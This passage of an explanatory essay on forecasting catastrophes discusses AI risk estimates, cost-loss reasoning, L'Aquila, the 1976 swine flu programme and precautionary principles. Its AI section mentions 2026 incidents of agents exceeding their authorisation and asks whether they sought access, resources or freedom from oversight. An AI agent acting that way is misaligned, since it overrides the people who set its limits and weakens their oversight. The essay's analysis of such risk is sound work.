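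People who defend these forecasts reply that events without a clear reference class still need estimates. There have been few nuclear escalations, yet governments have to consider how likely the next one is. Forecasters can also revise their estimates as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February, and until shortly before then some commentators were still predicting that it would not happen.

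That example helps less than it seems to, because wars have many precedents and the answer came within weeks. A better argument for stating numbers is that they expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. The inconsistency would have been hard to notice if she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely".

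Defenders also point out that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast when they say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate will find it hard to know which policies raise it.

These replies show that numbers are useful, but not that they are accurate. On the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people have neither past cases nor a tested theory. Their conclusion is too broad if it covers the whole argument, since the first two premises do have relevant records. They partly accept this, because they think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, although they warn that the definitions are often too easy to meet. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as performance in maths, physics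 and computer science exams.

They also object that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. That is true, but it applies to every use of the formula for credence, including the one for the LHC. Physicists could at least use evidence from old stars to put an upper limit on the background probability, whereas no comparable evidence limits it for AI.

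### Which input drives the disagreement

The formula can still show where two people disagree. Let c be the chance that people build and use highly capable systems by 2070. Let m be the chance that these systems cause a catastrophe if the argument about control is sound, r the reliability of that argument, and b the chance of a catastrophe from such systems if it is unsound (through deliberate misuse, for example). If there is no risk without such systems, then

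P(catastrophe) = c × [b + r × (m − b)]

The following figures are illustrations, chosen to give results in the range of published estimates. All three people accept that m is 80%.

| Person | c | r | b | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| Undecided | 75% | 10% | 1% | 6.7% |
| Worried | 100% | 80% | 20% | 68% |

The next table starts with the sceptic and replaces one of her inputs at a time with the worried person's figure.

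| Input changed | Sceptic's new credence |
|---|---|
| Chance that capable systems arrive (c) | 0.9% |
| Background probability (b) | 10% |
| Reliability of the argument about control (r) | 32% |

Agreement about AI progress would only double her credence, while agreement about the reliability of the control argument would multiply it by about seventy. Different inputs would change the exact figures, but disagreement about c, the chance that such systems ever arrive, still couldn't explain a gap this large. If the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction and Kokotajlo's 70% for catastrophe referred to the same event, and the two disagreed only about c, the superforecaster would have to give such systems about a 0.5% chance of ever arriving. The evidence on AI progress makes a figure that low hard to justify.

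If the control argument were completely refuted, the worried person would still give catastrophe a 20% chance, which is her background probability. She should therefore be able to describe the other routes to catastrophe and explain why she thinks they are so likely.

Evidence such as the 2026 incidents can also change how reliable people should consider the control argument. Suppose that agents would be three times as likely to exceed their authorisation if the argument were sound as if it were unsound. The reliability assigned to the argument should then rise from 1% to about 3% for the sceptic, from 10% to 25% for the undecided person, and from 80% to 92% for the worried person. Their credences in catastrophe would become about 1.2%, 16% and 75%. But the sceptic may answer that complicated software does unintended things whether or not the argument is sound. If she is right, the ratio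 is close to 1 and all three people's estimates should barely change. To answer her, researchers would need to find out whether agents exceed their authorisation at random, as faulty software would, or mostly in ways that gain them access, resources or freedom from oversight.

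## Setting the standard of evidence for action

Whether someone should take a precaution depends on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, how much harm the precaution would prevent, and how burdensome it would be. A sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.2% and a worried person who puts it at 75% can therefore agree on a precaution if its burden is small enough.

### The cost-loss rule

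Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Anyone who takes it pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it loses L if the disaster comes and nothing otherwise, which is an average cost of p × L, where p is the probability of the disaster. The precaution is the cheaper choice on average when

p > C ÷ L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits this rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The rule explains why one forecast can justify different decisions. If the chance of rain is 10%, a builder who can spend £100 to protect £5,000 of fresh concrete should do so, because the protection costs 2% of the possible loss. A family that could spend £10 to save a £20 picnic should take the risk, because the protection costs 50% of the possible loss.

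*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users who take a forecast "at face value", comparing it with their cost-loss ratio whether or not it is reliable. The dam model's forecast was 90%, but the council's credence was 54%. If a flood would cost £100 million, either figure justifies a £2 million repair, because both are far above the repair's ratio of 2%. A new dam at £70 million has a ratio of 70%, so the council would build it if it took the forecast at face value but not if it used its own credence.

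Better information about the probability is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the council thinks the chance of a burst is either 10% or 50%, and considers the two equally likely. The repair is worth buying either way. For the £30 million spillway, building it and not building it both cost £30 million on average. If a survey could reveal the true figure first, the council would build only in the 50% case, and its average cost would be

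0.5 × £10 million + 0.5 × £30 million = £20 million

The survey is therefore worth up to £10 million, if the dam can safely wait for it.

The p in the rule has to be the probability of disaster without the precaution. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that people would probably try to deflect an asteroid on course for the Earth, and that it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the plan to deflect makes the risk small. He doubts that anyone can define the risk from AI without precautions, since companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A published p(doom) usually doesn't specify which precautions it assumes, so we can't put it straight into the rule.

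The rule also counts only average costs. People buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit, because one large loss hurts them more than many small ones. Kent applies the same principle to deaths and concludes that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people is at least as bad as certainly killing one. If the city could never recover from the loss, the council might reasonably act at a probability below C ÷ L.

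### How much evidence is enough

Experts often announce a conclusion instead of a probability, such as that a dam is safe. Let F be the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by false reassurance. A warning does less harm on average when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If false reassurance would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the engineers should warn the city at anything above 1%. (This is the cost-loss rule again, because a false alarm wastes C and a missed warning costs an extra L − C.)

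Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance that accepting or rejecting a claim will be a harmful mistake. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this risk. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be should depend on how serious a mistake would be. He would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

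Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. That works well for the final probability, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists make similar judgements earlier in their research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes false alarms more likely and false reassurance less likely. The dam engineers make a similar choice when they decide whether a damp patch counts as a leak.

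The harm a disaster would cause is not evidence that the disaster will happen. A council member who dreads a flood can vote for the repair even if she thinks a flood is 3% likely, but her dread gives her no reason to raise that estimate to 30%. If the engineers raise their estimate to be safe and the council then applies a cautious threshold for action, they have counted the same harm twice. The engineers can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and explaining how they treated the borderline cases.

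### False reassurance at L'Aquila

For three months in early 2009, small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. A local amateur was predicting a large one, and on 31 March a commission of experts met to advise the government. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". He recorded the interview before the meeting, and it aired afterwards. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that officials at the press conference also said the scientists expected no major earthquake. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

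The reassurance was wrong even about whether the risk had risen or fallen. Because earthquakes cluster, the earlier tremors were a sign of greater danger. They could not have discharged much of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, which releases about a thousand times as much as the largest of them, at magnitude 4.3. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) calculated the chance, as of just before the earthquake struck, that one of at least magnitude 6.3 would occur within a day, in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*.

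| Basis of the estimate | Chance within a day |
|---|---|
| Long-run average for the area | 0.0002% |
| Standard models of how earthquakes cluster | 0.005% to 0.01% |
| Recent rate of tremors | 0.01% |
| Recent rate and recent mix of sizes | 0.45% |

(The 2016 paper prints 0.002% in the first row, but its own estimate of one such earthquake in 1,200 years implies 0.0002%.)

The last row uses a change in the tremors. Earthquakes in the area normally became ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, but in the final week they became only about 4.6 times rarer. A magnitude of 6.3 is five units above 1.3, the smallest the researchers counted, so this change alone raises the estimate about fiftyfold.

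To decide whether an evacuation would have been worthwhile, Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and tried several costs for moving people out. At $50 per person per day, evacuation is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of dying that day is above one in 20,000. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.45%, a person passes that threshold when the earthquake would have at least a 1.1% chance of killing her, and if it is 0.01%, the required chance rises to 50%. Using the estimate in the last row, people in the weakest houses, built of loose stone or mud, passed the threshold three days before the earthquake. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) had found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

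The 0.45% comes from an analysis done after the event. Gulia and colleagues accept that the method needs testing on many other sequences, including those that ended without a large earthquake. Even if the figure were right, a city that evacuated every time the estimated probability reached 0.45% would see no large earthquake the next day in more than 99 cases out of 100.

Residents could take a much less disruptive precaution by going outdoors after a tremor. A night in the car is unpleasant but does little harm, so it can be sensible at probabilities far too low to justify evacuating a city. Prosecutors said that 29 people who would otherwise have left their homes stayed inside because of the reassurance, and died. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), an economics paper on the survivors, likewise reports that they described a false sense of security, and adds that the public statements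 contradicted the commission's conclusions. If an official had said "the danger is much higher than usual, though still below 1% a day", people could have weighed the risk against a cold night outdoors.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, replied that the prosecution had never claimed otherwise. He faulted the defendants for giving false reassurance, or for leaving it uncorrected when they alone knew the evidence. The scientists' lawyers argued that their clients weren't responsible for De Bernardinis's words and that nobody had proved the meeting caused the deaths. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed this a year later, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records.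 Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. Shore's argument against the scientists failed in law, but he identified the mistake correctly. The public heard that there wouldn't be a large earthquake, when the evidence supported only the claim that nobody could predict one.

After the disaster, an international commission recommended that officials set in advance the probability that triggers each level of alert, by comparing costs and benefits (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, 2011). Officials who have already agreed on a threshold are less able to change it to suit the public mood.

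### A false alarm in 1976

Acting on a warning can also do harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of an influenza strain related to one found in pigs, and tests suggested that about 200 others on the base had caught it. Some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and from October more than 40 million people received the vaccine. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

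The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%. If a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone would have saved half of them (both figures are invented), the programme would have saved 500 lives on average at 2% and 5,000 at 20%. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,150 cases of paralysis and, if 5% of those were fatal, about 110 deaths. On these figures, the plan was justified in March even at the lowest expert estimate.

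By October the evidence had changed, because nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. If a pandemic strain had a 90% chance of showing itself by then, Bayes' rule lowers the experts' range to between 0.2% and 2.4%. The programme would then save between 50 and 600 lives on average, so the range now lies on both sides of the 110 deaths. (Officials did not yet know about those.)

Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Making and storing it would have cost money but would not have paralysed anyone. Officials worried that influenza would spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people from a stockpile. That was a serious concern in March, but officials could have planned a review for the autumn and said beforehand what evidence would lead them to stop the programme.

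### Precautionary principles

Some people think that potential catastrophes call for a different rule, the precautionary principle. Its mildest version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the cost-loss rule, which doesn't require certainty either. The stronger versions differ mainly in which scenarios they count.

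| Version | Scenarios that count | What to do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Shue | Massive losses from a mechanism that scientists understand and can see building up | Prevent them, unless the cost is excessive |
| Gardiner | Realistic outcomes, some of them unacceptable, without usable probabilities | Choose the option with the least bad worst case, if other options offer little extra gain that matters |
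| Steel | Harm through a scientifically plausible mechanism | Take a precaution that doesn't create a comparable threat, at the lowest cost |
| Taleb and colleagues | Irreversible ruin that could spread through the whole system | Don't take the action without near-certainty that it is safe |

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took most of his conditions from John Rawls, who had asked when it is rational to consider only the worst case. The conditions are restrictive, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply if the council has a usable base rate for dams, or if it would have to give up large benefits from the reservoir. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, wants stricter precautions against more serious possible harms, and doesn't require people to ignore probabilities where they have them.

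Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go furthest. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they argue that the harm from ruin is effectively infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They also point out that small risks add up. Someone who takes a one in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops, which they think could cause global harm, but leave nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its harm is more local.

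The argument about repetition is sound for a risk that people keep taking at the same level. It gives less support to Taleb and colleagues' recommendation to treat every single risk of ruin as inevitable. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each new risk were half as large as the last, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000. Treating ruin as infinitely harmful also creates a difficulty when both choices carry a chance of it. If banning a crop had any chance of leading to a global famine that ended civilisation, both banning and allowing it would have infinite expected harm, and the principle could not rank them. One could choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but that requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

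Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes this objection to strong precautionary principles in general. Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky action also forbids the precautions. People who think it gives clear advice have usually noticed only one of the dangers. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects people from side effects but lets others die of the disease. The dam council could empty the reservoir and then face a drought. Steel's version avoids much of the objection because it rules out precautions that bring a comparable threat. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people count the costs and dangers of preventing them.

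### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The cost-loss rule also works badly in extreme cases. Suppose a stranger asks you for £10 and promises to use magic to give you a quintillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The expected gain is 1,000 days, so under the rule you should pay him. If you think the chance is even smaller, he can promise more days. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

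Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has examined the same weakness in public debates, where people argue from the mere possibility of disaster. He recommends looking for the opposite possibility. For example, a new crop might, in some unknown way, either cause a famine or prevent one. If neither possibility has more support, they cancel out, and the decision should depend on effects for which there is evidence. Hansson would still take a mere possibility more seriously when a technology is very new, when its effects could spread without limit, or when it disturbs a complex system such as the climate.

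Cancellation works only if the two possibilities are equally likely. In the mugging, suppose you think there is also a chance that paying the stranger would cost you a quintillion happy days. If you put the chance of the gain 1% higher than the chance of the loss, you still expect to gain ten days by paying, so you would still pay the stranger. With stakes this large, almost any evidence that one possibility is more likely, however weak, is enough to determine whether you pay.

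Another response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, perhaps one in a billion. This stops the mugger but allows people to split a large risk into many small ones. A company could run a million projects, each with a one in two billion chance of disaster, and ignore every one, although their combined risk is about one in 2,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the total risk from a policy of accepting such projects. A third response is to lower the credence as the promised reward grows, because a liar can promise a quintillion days as easily as ten. That is reasonable when a stranger claims magic powers, but it helps little with a laboratory accident, where nobody chose the size of the stakes to win an argument.

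Most disputed forecasts of catastrophe are not this extreme. People routinely insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, so a well-founded 1% chance of losing everything is an ordinary reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Pascal's wager when they criticise people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. But they also object to acting on a 1% chance of a disaster that kills billions, on the grounds that no sound method produced the 1%.

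### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even a well-founded probability doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, or who should decide. Compton reportedly set the risk limit for the first atomic bomb test himself, and the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider initially judged its safety by their own standards. Kent objects that such people may not share the public's view of risk, and that the laboratories had chosen the reviewers. He wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

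To show how much the choice of standard matters, Kent multiplies one published upper bound on the collider's risk by the world's population, then 6 billion, and gets up to 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called this multiplication "absurd". Some of those involved preferred to accept any risk smaller than that of a large asteroid impact. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy if it pointed out how many people die of natural causes anyway.

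He draws a comparison with British rules for nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about a billion times as many people, so a consistent limit would be about one in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

The arithmetic is fair, but no safety argument could justify a credence that low. Even if the argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, the background probability would have to be below one in a billion to meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. That limit can apply either to the risk that a model calculates or to what people should believe after allowing for mistakes. If it applies to what people should believe, it would probably rule out any experiment for which someone could describe a disaster. Kent accepts that benefits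 may count on the other side, including a small chance of a discovery that saves a great many lives, but he says a laboratory that relies on this should admit that it is taking a risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, a government that forbids companies to publish their AI models openly has to explain the forecast behind the ban to the people it disadvantages, and citing a good forecaster's estimate of 10% would not explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible.

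A reader of their essay replies that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low, and asks why policies should have to make sense if it is low but not if it is high. This is a strong reply, because a decision not to restrict something also imposes burdens on people who never agreed to them. If the council leaves the dam alone, taxpayers in the upper city save money and residents of the lower city bear the risk. Both groups are entitled to see the evidence before the council decides whether to build a spillway.
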